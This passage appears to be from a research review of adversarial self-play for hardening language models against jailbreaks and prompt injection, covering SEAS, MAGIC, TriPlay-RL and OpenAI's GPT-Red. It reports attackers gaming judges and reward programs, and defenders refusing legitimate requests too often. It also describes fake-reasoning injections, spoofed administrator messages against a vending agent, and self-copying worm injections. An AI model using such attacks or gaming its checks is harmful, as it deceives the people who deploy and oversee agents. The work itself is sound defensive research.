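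SEAS trains both the attacker and the target on their failures as well as their successes. In each round, the attacker writes five attacks for each of 5,000 seed prompts, and the target answers every attack five times. A classifier then labels the 125,000 answers as safe or harmful. When the same attack gets both safe and harmful answers, SEAS pairs them and trains the target to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely. The attacker learns in the same way, from pairs of successful and unsuccessful attacks.

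Diao and colleagues tested SEAS on a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to follow instructions but had no additional safety training. On their own static test of about 2,000 prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 62.2% to 7.0% over three rounds. After two rounds it was 11.0%, compared with 32.9% for their rerun of MART.

They also tested every version of the attacker against every version of the defender, and these results are much less encouraging. The original attacker's success rate fell from 54.9% against the original defender to 3.1% against the final one, but the final attacker succeeded in 74.0% of attempts against the final defender.

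The defender had trained on attacks from the previous version of the attacker, so it had become very good at resisting old attacks but was unfamiliar with the newest ones, and the attacker had moved further ahead. Judged by the static test alone, three rounds would seem to have nearly solved the problem.

### Separate models: MAGIC

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) give the attacker and defender separate weights in *MAGIC*, arguing that opposite goals pull a shared model in conflicting directions. An ordinary Llama model often refuses to write jailbreaks, so before self-play begins they train the attacker on examples that cover 20 ways of disguising a request, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

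Training then alternates between the two models. While the attacker is frozen, the defender writes several answers to each attack, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Then the defender is frozen, and the attacker writes several versions of each seed and is trained the same way. Half of the 30,000 seeds are harmless, as in Self-RedTeam.

MAGIC's reward design seems to have a weakness. Its refusal reward depends on whether the *seed* was harmful, and the attacker gets no reward for keeping the seed's intent. As written, the rules let an attacker turn a harmful seed into an innocent question and avoid a full loss when the defender correctly answers it. Self-RedTeam avoids this particular problem by having the judge label the rewritten prompt.

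On Qwen 7B, MAGIC reduced attack success on the WildJailbreak static test from 70.1% to 19.8%. Wen and colleagues measured 44.2% for the published Self-RedTeam model on the same test. However, the judge for this test, Qwen3Guard, also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, which could bias the results in MAGIC's favour.

In a second set of tests, with GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC again did better than Self-RedTeam, but by a smaller margin. PAIR succeeded on 44.4% of HarmBench requests against the original model, 31.9% against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against MAGIC. AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger automated attacker, succeeded on 75.0%, 66.9% and 54.7% respectively. MAGIC's advantage over Self-RedTeam seems real, but MAGIC is still vulnerable to AutoDAN-Turbo, which succeeded more than half the time.

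The X-Teaming results support the earlier doubts about long conversations. Wen and colleagues tried ten strategies per request and found that at least one worked on 94.9% of requests against the original 7B model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC. Counted per attack prompt, Self-RedTeam lowered the success rate only from 50.7% to 50.4%, while MAGIC lowered it to 43.0%.

Wen and colleagues also ran the experiment missing from the Self-RedTeam paper. They froze the attacker after its initial training, so it could still disguise requests but no longer learned, and trained only the defender. On Qwen 7B, attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, lower than the 19.8% for full self-play, where the attacker also kept learning.

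The full game produced a more useful model. It answered 94.5% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 81.2% for the model trained with the frozen attacker, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.2%, compared with 23.5%. A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more often, so the frozen attacker didn't necessarily produce a better defender. In this experiment, the improving attacker seems to have helped the defender avoid unnecessary refusals, but the results are poor evidence for the usual argument for self-play, that a defender needs an improving attacker to become harder to jailbreak.

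### Replaying past failures: Safety Self-Play

A defender that trains only on the latest attacks may forget how to handle earlier ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* with Safety Self-Play. Like Self-RedTeam, it uses one model as both attacker and defender, but it also keeps a pool of past failures and revisits them during training.

The judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The program converts that score into two rewards that always add up to 1:

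$$r_{\text{attack}}=\frac{\text{score}-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{defence}}=\frac{5-\text{score}}{4}$$

If the defender's reward is below 0.5, its prompt enters the pool. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the goal it was pursuing enters a separate pool. The program then chooses what to replay by giving each item a priority:

$$\text{priority}=(1-r)+\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here r is the item's most recent reward, n is the number of times the program has replayed it, and N is the number of items in the pool. The first term favours bad failures, and the second favours rarely replayed items.

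Each pool settled at roughly 80 items. In a pool of 80, a complete failure with a reward of 0 and nine replays has a priority of 1.94. A milder failure with a reward of 0.25 and no replays has a priority of 3.71, so it is replayed first. The program removes an item once its reward reaches 0.5.

Wang and colleagues report that their system reduced PAIR's success rate on Qwen 7B from 80.4% to 2.4%. The rate was 5.5% without replay and 4.5% with randomly chosen replays, so replay seems to help, but most of the reduction happens without it. Splitting the model into a separate attacker and defender raised the rate to 6.9%, which conflicts with MAGIC's argument for separate weights.

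Two inconsistencies are reasons to be careful with these figures. Wang and colleagues say that the full system was consistently the best in their ablations, but random replay did slightly better in a few cases, including PAIR on their Mistral model. For one attack on Vicuna, the success rate with the full system is 5.1% in the main results but 10.1% in the ablations.

The training data is a bigger concern because all 5,000 goals are harmful and a refusal earns the defender the maximum reward, so nothing in the reward discourages it from refusing everything. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, an over-refusal test. The four other defences in the comparison refused more, but without a figure for the original model, it is unclear how much of the over-refusal the training caused. Qwen's score on MMLU also fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

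### Training the judge: TriPlay-RL

All of these systems rely on a judge that stays fixed while the attacker and defender learn. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge, as a third player. The attacker, defender and judge begin as copies of the same Qwen3 model, and training updates them one after another.

The judge places each answer in one of three classes. A harmful answer earns the defender −1, a plain refusal earns 0, and a safe answer that offers useful guidance earns +1. This scoring is close to what Theorem 1 assumes, and it gives the defender a reason to do more than refuse, even though all the seeds are harmful. The judge also trains on answers collected during the game, with labels decided by a vote among several other models.

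After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14B defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, both static tests. The defender's scores on reasoning and coding tests stayed within about one percentage point of the original model's.

It is less clear that training the judge contributed much to this. The 14B judge was right 97.0% of the time before training and improved only to 98.2%. The smaller judges improved more but remained poor, with the 4B model rising from 48.2% to 56.2% and the 8B model from 54.9% to 64.3%. Tan and colleagues ran ablations on the attacker, but none that froze the judge and measured the effect on the defender. Training the judge could still help in a longer game, where the other players have more time to find its mistakes, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

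### Comparing the systems

All six systems deal with jailbreaks, and none of the tests in the table involved a live human attacker. People contributed some of the text. For example, crowdworkers supplied part of the SEAS dataset, but they could not see the trained model's replies and try again.

| System | How the loop works | Main result (attack success rate) | Live human attackers in this test |
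|---|---|---|---|
| MART, Ge and colleagues | Attacker and target update in rounds, and the target trains on its own safe answers | 32.9% after two rounds on the SEAS static test, per reply, in a rerun by Diao and colleagues | None |
| SEAS, Diao and colleagues | Both models update in rounds, using pairs of good and bad outputs | 62.2% to 7.0% on the SEAS static test, per reply | None |
| Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues | One model plays both roles and learns from both at every step | 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak with Qwen2.5 14B, one try per prompt | None |
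| MAGIC, Wen and colleagues | Separate attacker and defender train in alternation | 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak with Qwen2.5 7B, per prompt | None |
| Safety Self-Play, Wang and colleagues | One model plays both roles and revisits past failures | 80.4% to 2.4% under PAIR with Qwen2.5 7B, per the paper's adversarial-prompt measure | None |
| TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues | Attacker, defender and judge are separate models and all learn | 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench with Qwen3 14B, per test prompt | None |

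The systems should not be ranked by these numbers, because the papers use different judges and settings. PAIR's success rate against the original Qwen 7B model, before any defence, is 30.5% according to Liu and colleagues, 44.4% according to Wen and colleagues and 80.4% according to Wang and colleagues. That gap of about 50 points is larger than most of the improvements these papers report.

Comparing the relative improvement under each set-up is safer, and it gives a more modest picture of Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced PAIR's success rate on Qwen 7B by 39%. The reduction was 28% in the MAGIC paper and 17% in the AdvGame paper. Researchers have more incentive to get the most out of their own method than a competitor's, so the true figure could lie anywhere in that range. All three papers found an improvement, though, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

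## Self-play at production scale: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI described a self-play run far larger than any of these, aimed mainly at prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented run in language-model safety. The run produced GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI keeps for internal use. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three public models: Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna.

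Many of the defenders in this game are agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as web search, email or a command line. Suppose an employer asks an agent to read the job applications in an inbox and email back a shortlist. The applications come from strangers, and any one of them could contain an injected instruction to send the other candidates' details to an outside address.

### What the attacker can see and change

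An attacker with no restrictions could win this game by, for example, rewriting the employer's request. The defender would then practise against an attack that no outsider could carry out. Wallace and colleagues therefore specify a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can see and do.

GPT-Red can edit a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. In the hiring example, it could rewrite the body of one email. If the agent were making slides, GPT-Red could alter a market report the agent had downloaded. It can't edit privileged files, such as the one where users leave standing instructions for a coding agent. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace.

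Ordinary programs and language models check each attack against these limits. They may also require the attack to match the format of the tool's normal output or stay under a certain length. Wallace and colleagues say they examined these checks and found them highly effective, but give no error rate.

GPT-Red can also test a limited number of attacks on the defender. After each test, it sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each token it wrote. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack nearly worked. Someone who plants an injection on a web page would rarely learn this much about a stranger's agent. The extra information exposes the defender to stronger attacks in training, but GPT-Red's success rates therefore don't estimate how often real outsiders would succeed.

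### How GPT-Red tests and revises

GPT-Red can test and revise an attack before submitting it, whereas the attackers in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC get a score only after submitting their prompt. GPT-Red works at a command line and saves a draft attack to a file. A tool then inserts the draft in the right place, runs the defender and returns the result with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can edit the file and try again until it accepts a draft or runs out of time.

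Because it can write code, GPT-Red can also generate dozens of variations and test them in parallel. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender had instructions to protect a four-digit PIN, and GPT-Red worked it out by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues measured how much the tool helps, using a prompted attacker whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker made either a set number of independent tries or the same number in sequence, where it could learn from each result. They used direct prompt injections and counted a scenario as broken if at least one try succeeded. Sequential tries worked better than independent ones, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

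### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

Training an attacker on this scale required a huge number of realistic situations to attack. OpenAI made them from the large collections of everyday agent tasks it already uses to train its models. Wallace and colleagues converted these tasks by pausing the defender partway through and letting the attacker edit something the defender was about to read. As OpenAI adds new kinds of tasks to its normal training, it can convert them the same way.

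The indirect prompt injections cover web browsing, services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, developer-defined functions, and coding. In some versions, the attack has to be an image, so GPT-Red uses an image generator to make, for example, a scanned document or a banner advertisement on a web page. If the fake document replaces a real one, it must keep the facts the defender needs to complete the original task.

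In the simpler direct prompt injections, a system or developer message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a fixed format, and the attacker writes a later message with less authority. A program can check whether the defender broke the rule, which avoids many of the problems with using a language model as the judge.

The attacker also tries to jailbreak the defender by steering a conversation towards help that the defender should refuse. A judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. Wallace and colleagues reject any attack in which the attacker supplies the forbidden content and asks only for a translation or some other superficial change. This rule addresses the problem Nguyen and colleagues found, where a judge could count a translated request as a successful jailbreak.

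### The training loop

Each round has seven steps, which the hiring agent can illustrate:

1. The training program picks a situation: a conversation, a set of files and a defender. Here, the employer has asked for a shortlist.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, such as the body of one application, and a goal, such as leaking the other candidates' details. It also gives GPT-Red the background it needs.
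3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the test runs.
4. The program checks that the attack and the situation are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the final attack and restarts the defender from that point.
6. It works out the rewards by checking whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the original task.
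7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 5 starts a new run, so an attack that worked once by luck in testing may fail in the run that counts. This favours attacks that work reliably.

Step 6 makes this game different from the one in Theorem 1, where a defender could always score 0 by refusing everything. In this game, if an agent ignores the injection but never delivers the shortlist, the attacker has failed, but the agent has also failed at part of its job. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and refusing everything is a poor strategy for the defender. Some of the direct injections, however, use symmetric rewards, where one side wins and the other loses.

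GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best frontier model at the time. Its opponents were a range of earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues say this range helped keep the attacks varied. They also mixed in some of OpenAI's standard training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and using software.

According to Wallace and colleagues, the total compute was roughly what OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production GPT-5 models, but they don't give a figure in processor-hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a separate automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Self-RedTeam's run on Llama without auxiliary data took about 11 processor-hours on newer chips.

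### Does the attacker need to learn?

MAGIC's defender resisted more jailbreaks after training against a frozen attacker than after the full self-play game, so self-play may not be the better method. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar comparison with direct prompt injections. They used a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender and an internal model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests as the attacker. They did not use GPT-Red in this comparison.

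They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

- a prompted attacker that could not test its attacks,
- a prompted attacker that could test and revise them,
- an attacker that learned through self-play.

The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This comparison is better evidence for self-play than anything in the small-model papers because it includes a prompted attacker with the same ability to test and revise.

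The test may have favoured self-play, though. Wallace and colleagues scored the defenders on the six sets of attacks in their direct-injection benchmarks. Four came from trained attackers, one from a mix of trained and prompted attackers, and one from people, so a defender that had practised against a trained attacker would have an advantage on most of them. They also don't report, for this comparison, whether any defender became more likely to refuse legitimate requests, which is where MAGIC's frozen attacker did badly.

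The attacker's success rate rose and fell during self-play as the attacker found a strategy that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was apparently gaining general skill and not just adjusting to its latest opponent.

### The fake-reasoning attack

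Early in training, the attacker used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. It later learned a much more effective attack, which Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought.

Many models write out private reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In a fake-reasoning attack, the attacker imitates this reasoning in a message or document, so that the model appears to have already considered the situation and decided to do what the attacker wants. The model then treats this as its own earlier conclusion and acts on it. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, compared the attack in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked.

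The attack exploits the weakness the NCSC described, because a model that partly relies on how text sounds can mistake part of a document for its own reasoning.

A separate team told MIT Technology Review that it had come up with an attack very similar to GPT-Red's at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the team first described theirs in public, and has added an acknowledgement to its paper. Whoever was first, people found a very similar attack without a training run of this size.

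### GPT-Red against real and simulated agents

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its own office. Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs, ran the machine, talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red tried to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, make Vendy order an item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three against the live agent by including false information that made its message seem to come from an administrator.

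In the blog post *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), OpenAI presents this as a test with incomplete knowledge of the target. But GPT-Red had two advantages that an ordinary customer would not have had. It had a description of Vendy, and it could practise on a simulation that closely matched the real agent and showed which tools it called.

A second exercise shows more clearly what the training added. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without that training each try to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They ran each attacker three times, and both could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. So a strong general model was already a capable attacker, and training helped mostly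 on difficult targets.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against earlier models, not GPT-5.6. It then used the finished attacker to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, where they were part of a much larger mixture of capability and safety tasks.

The controlled comparison tested a defender that learned together with its attacker. OpenAI first trained an attacker through self-play, then used its attacks to train a new defender, GPT-5.6. The comparison didn't test that procedure, so it supports the general idea that trained attackers give defenders better practice but doesn't show how much GPT-5.6 gained.

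OpenAI kept some of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. For one set of indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues ran each attack several times against a defender to measure how often it worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and all of the coding tasks. A good score on these tests therefore requires some generalisation to stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't require resisting a new attacker, because GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both halves.

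Models before GPT-5.6 also benefited from this work. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described OpenAI's automated red teaming with reinforcement learning for its browser agent. OpenAI also trained several precursors to GPT-Red and used their attacks on earlier production models. Wallace and colleagues date the first use to GPT-5.2 in the paper, but OpenAI dates it to GPT-5.3 in the blog post.

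The difference between the paper and the blog post affects how to read the older results. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injections in connected services such as email rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2 on a static test, by far the largest jump between models. A precursor may have contributed to that jump if the paper is right, but not if the blog post is.

### Results against machine-written attacks

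OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 range from almost no failures to failures on nearly half of the attacks, mostly because the tests include different attacks.

OpenAI reports in its blog post that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red on the scenarios from an earlier public competition, letting it test and revise its attacks against each model. It succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the exact rates from an August update to the system card: 3.77% for Sol (the most capable model), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

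Resistance to direct fake-reasoning attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the indirect attacks that OpenAI held out of training, depending on the set. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and "fewer than 23%" of the time on GPT-5.6.

The table puts all of these as failure rates, so lower is better.

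| Test | Type of attack | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attempts | Direct injection | No matching figure | 0.05% (Sol) | Attempts |
| Competition scenarios, rerun with GPT-Red | Indirect injection | No matching figure | 3.77% (Sol) | Attempts |
| Fake-reasoning set | Direct injection | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% | Attacks in a fixed set |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Indirect injection | No matching figure | 11% to just under 50% | Average failure rate on each set |
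| Strongest attacks, reported by MIT Technology Review | Prompt injection, kind not specified | Over 90% (GPT-5) | Under 23% | Share of attacks that worked |

The two lowest figures need the most careful interpretation. OpenAI calculates them by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender. But GPT-Red is supposed to use many of those queries to explore, so its early drafts lower the rate. If it made 50 queries in each scenario, a rate of 3.77% would mean about two successes per scenario on average. GPT-Red could have broken every scenario about twice, or it could have succeeded on every query in fewer than 4% of scenarios and failed in the rest, a difference that would matter to anyone relying on the agent.

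The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* made the related point that a sizeable number of attacks would get through if someone made hundreds or thousands of attempts. The 3.77% is a share of attempts, whereas OpenAI's blog post reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement.

In other ways, the tests are harsher than real use. They leave out the separate safeguards that OpenAI runs around its models, and GPT-Red gets feedback that few outsiders would have. The held-out sets also include attacks that OpenAI selected for their strength, so a failure rate of nearly 50% on one of those sets doesn't mean that half of all injections work on GPT-5.6.

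A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.6 was tested against the same attacker that had written its training attacks. Such a test can overstate robustness, as it did in SEAS, where the final defender resisted the original attacker but not the newest one. GPT-Red can adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during a test, so this is a better test than replaying old attacks, but its weights were trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and then run it again, but Wallace and colleagues don't report that experiment.

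### How much of the improvement came from GPT-Red?

For the direct-injection benchmarks, Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had been trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from a strong trained attacker. GPT-5.6 is several releases newer, and OpenAI changed much more than safety training between the two. Wallace and colleagues don't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

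In the system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against adaptive, multi-message jailbreaks. On a static test of injections in search results and software functions, resistance rose from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for Sol. Together, these results are rough evidence that newer models are not simply becoming better at resisting every kind of attack, since jailbreak resistance should then have improved too.

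GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, attacks over several messages and images. GPT-5.6 improved most where GPT-Red had trained most, and stayed about the same where it had trained less. We would expect this pattern if GPT-Red's attacks caused the improvement, but OpenAI describes the jailbreak results as directional, and the tests aren't comparable enough to settle the question.

MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation, which would be easy for human attackers. X-Teaming exposed the same gap in the small models. OpenAI still uses human red teamers, and sometimes has GPT-Red generate variations of an attack that a person found.

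### Capability and over-refusal

A model can become harder to attack by refusing more requests, as LLM-LAT did. OpenAI says in its blog post that this did not happen with GPT-5.6. The company reports that it tested general capabilities and ran dedicated over-refusal tests, and that normal capabilities were unaffected.

OpenAI published very little to support this. The blog post gives no over-refusal figures, and the paper says OpenAI measured over-refusal but doesn't report the result. In the system card, GPT-5.6 scores higher than GPT-5.5 on several general capability tests, including a test of answers to health professionals. But those scores compare two different models, so they can't show whether the adversarial training made GPT-5.6 worse in ways that other improvements masked.

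The claim is still plausible. The defender earns the reward only if it finishes its original task, so it has a direct reason not to stop at the first suspicious sentence. The small systems that refused too much often lacked such a reward. However, a test of how often GPT-5.6 ignores *legitimate* instructions in documents is missing. For example, a model that had learned to distrust every file would fail if an employer asked it to follow the steps in an attached file.

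### GPT-6 Astra and self-copying injections

OpenAI continued this training with its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% of queries for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

These are the same automated tests that OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.6, and they can measure little further progress. OpenAI describes the direct test as saturated. A near-perfect score could therefore mean that Astra is very hard to attack or that the tests' attacks are no longer hard enough to find its weaknesses.

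The jailbreak results are more informative because this time OpenAI kept some of the attackers out of training. Half of the prompts in its static jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also used adaptive attackers that worked over several messages and were, by its account, quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. In the adaptive tests, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, which is much stricter than averaging over queries. OpenAI says it used new robustness techniques for Astra, so the gains may not all come from self-play.

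OpenAI has also extended the list of goals it gives its attackers. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a September article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, reported on an OpenAI blog post about injections that copy themselves. Such an injection makes an agent repeat it in whatever the agent sends, such as an email, so that it can reach the next agent. OpenAI found these injections in June while using its automated attackers to train GPT-5.6, and said it had seen no sign of them outside its training environments.

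OpenAI's attackers found these injections after researchers gave them self-copying as a goal, which OpenAI now uses when training future models. The attackers were good at finding ways to do what researchers asked, but people still had to think of the kind of harm to look for.

### Other laboratories

Wallace and colleagues mention related work by Google and Anthropic only briefly. They cite a 2025 paper by Shi, Lin and colleagues on defending Google's Gemini models as one of the earlier efforts that either prompted an attacker model or trained one on narrow goals in a few environments. Their example of the usual approach of training on collected attacks is Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

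By this account, neither company had described an attacker trained at anything like GPT-Red's scale. But the account is a competitor's summary and covers only what the two companies chose to publish. OpenAI itself used precursors to GPT-Red in production models for months before it released the paper.

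## How the training loop goes wrong

Both players in a self-play game can keep earning good rewards while the defender becomes no safer in use. The attacker can repeat one trick or win by fooling the judge, and the defender can refuse every request. The two can also become good only against each other, which is the hardest of these failures to detect from the training loop alone.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

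Diversity collapse is the tendency of a trained attacker to repeat one or a few kinds of attack. Perez and colleagues' attacker was an early example. In December 2024, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tried to fix this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* by rewarding attacks that differed from the attacker's past attempts.

Liu and colleagues measured the collapse in jailbreak variety by training one attacker against a fixed defender and another through self-play, then having GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. The effective number of tactics, roughly how many equally common tactics would give the same variety, was 1.9 for the first attacker and 4.6 for the second. The first attacker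 kept returning to themes such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it was supposed to disguise.

Two later experiments, also on jailbreaks, suggest that a learning defender is not enough. They weaken what looks like a strong argument for self-play, that a defender who learns to stop one trick forces the attacker to find another.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14B Qwen attacker and a small Microsoft defender together in three separate runs. Tava measured how varied the attacks on the same request were by the distance between their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. By the end of training, the average distance had shrunk by 37% to 39%. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Attacks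 that framed the request as fiction or a thought experiment grew from 14% of successful attacks to 63%.

The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared a learning defender with a frozen one. The learning defender delayed the collapse in attacker diversity but did not prevent it. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the attacker kept 89% of its original spread against the learning defender and 50% against the frozen one. After 24 rounds, the figures were 55% and 52%.

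Even the delay is uncertain, because Tava ran each version only once and the two attackers had already diverged before the first defender update, when their training was still identical. Some of the loss of spread also comes from attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. After a correction for length, the attackers kept 68% and 57% of their spread.

Self-play preserved variety for Liu and colleagues but not for Tava. One likely reason is that Tava's defender learned very little. It got only about 12 training steps per update, and near the end the attacker still succeeded in 57% to 65% of its attempts. An attacker that succeeds that often is under little pressure to change its attacks. Liu and colleagues' defender, by contrast, was avoiding harmful answers in nearly every round by the end.

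Tava traces the collapse to the reward, which pays for success and nothing else. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each request, and training favours those that do better than the group's average. Suppose half of the 16 share a favourite opening, and five of those eight succeed, against four of the other eight. The average reward is 9/16, or about 0.56, and the standard deviation is about 0.50. The average advantages are then

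$$\text{favourite: }\frac{0.625-0.5625}{0.496}\approx+0.13,\qquad \text{others: }\frac{0.5-0.5625}{0.496}\approx-0.13$$

Training therefore makes the other attacks less likely on average, although half of them worked. Something similar happened in the experiment. In the last four rounds against the learning defender, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. The attacker was abandoning methods that worked about half the time, and a defender needs to practise against them.

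Halving the attacker's learning rate didn't solve the problem. The attacker kept 71% of its spread after 24 rounds, but it was also less successful. At similar levels of success, its attacks were less varied than those of the attacker trained at the full rate.

For prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues tried a different remedy, which was to train the attacker against many defenders. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker had often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker facing several defenders with different weaknesses has to work out which weakness each one has, whereas one trick may be enough to beat a single defender. The researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found against each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring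 them to each defender.

However, they don't report how varied the attacks were with one defender and with nine, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A large group of defenders also helps only if its members fail in different ways. The fake-reasoning attack worked on a wide range of models, and an attacker could fall back on a similar attack against every defender.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, stop training early and keep the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levels off. They argue that after this point neither side improves, and the defender risks overfitting to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. Stopping early limits the damage from collapse but doesn't produce any new attacks.

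There is surprisingly little evidence that more varied attacks produce a better defender. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the version of self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks. On Qwen 14B, its defender beat the one trained with reasoning on two of four static jailbreak tests and lost on the other two. Removing the reasoning changes the defender as well as the attacker, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but a defender's robustness still can't be inferred from the number of tactics used against it in training.

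### Attacks that fool the judge

An attacker earns its reward whenever the judge records a success, even if the defender did nothing wrong. In the direct prompt injections that Wallace and colleagues studied, where the judge is often a program, attackers learned to exploit unclear rules. For example, if a rule bans symbols, the attacker might ask for a reply in a writing system whose characters the program counts as symbols, so the program records a broken rule even though the defender only answered an ordinary request.

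Other attacks used tasks that language models do badly, such as producing very deeply nested data without a formatting mistake. The defender then broke its formatting rule because it couldn't do the task, not because it had obeyed the wrong person.

These attacks have some value, since a company whose chatbot produces broken data still has a problem. But a defender that trains on them may learn the quirks of the checking program instead of whose instructions to follow. The same issue affects the results for GPT-5.6, because one of the six direct-injection benchmarks consists of short attacks that exploit ambiguities in the task or the reward program. Some of the improvement on that benchmark could come from the model getting better at guessing what the program will accept.

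An attacker can also win by changing the task, for example by turning a harmless seed prompt into a harmful request. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its success rate stayed high, but the share of rewrites that kept the original label fell to about 60%, so some of that success came from changing the task.

Validity checks are the main remedy, and they differ in how heavily they penalize cheating. An attacker that cheats loses only part of its reward in Liu and colleagues' game, but all of it in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues also reject jailbreaks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. This filter keeps the training realistic, but it excludes attacks that look nothing like a normal conversation, which real attackers can still use.

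The defender can exploit the judge too, by learning to write harmful answers that the judge rates as safe. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think this does not explain their jailbreak results.

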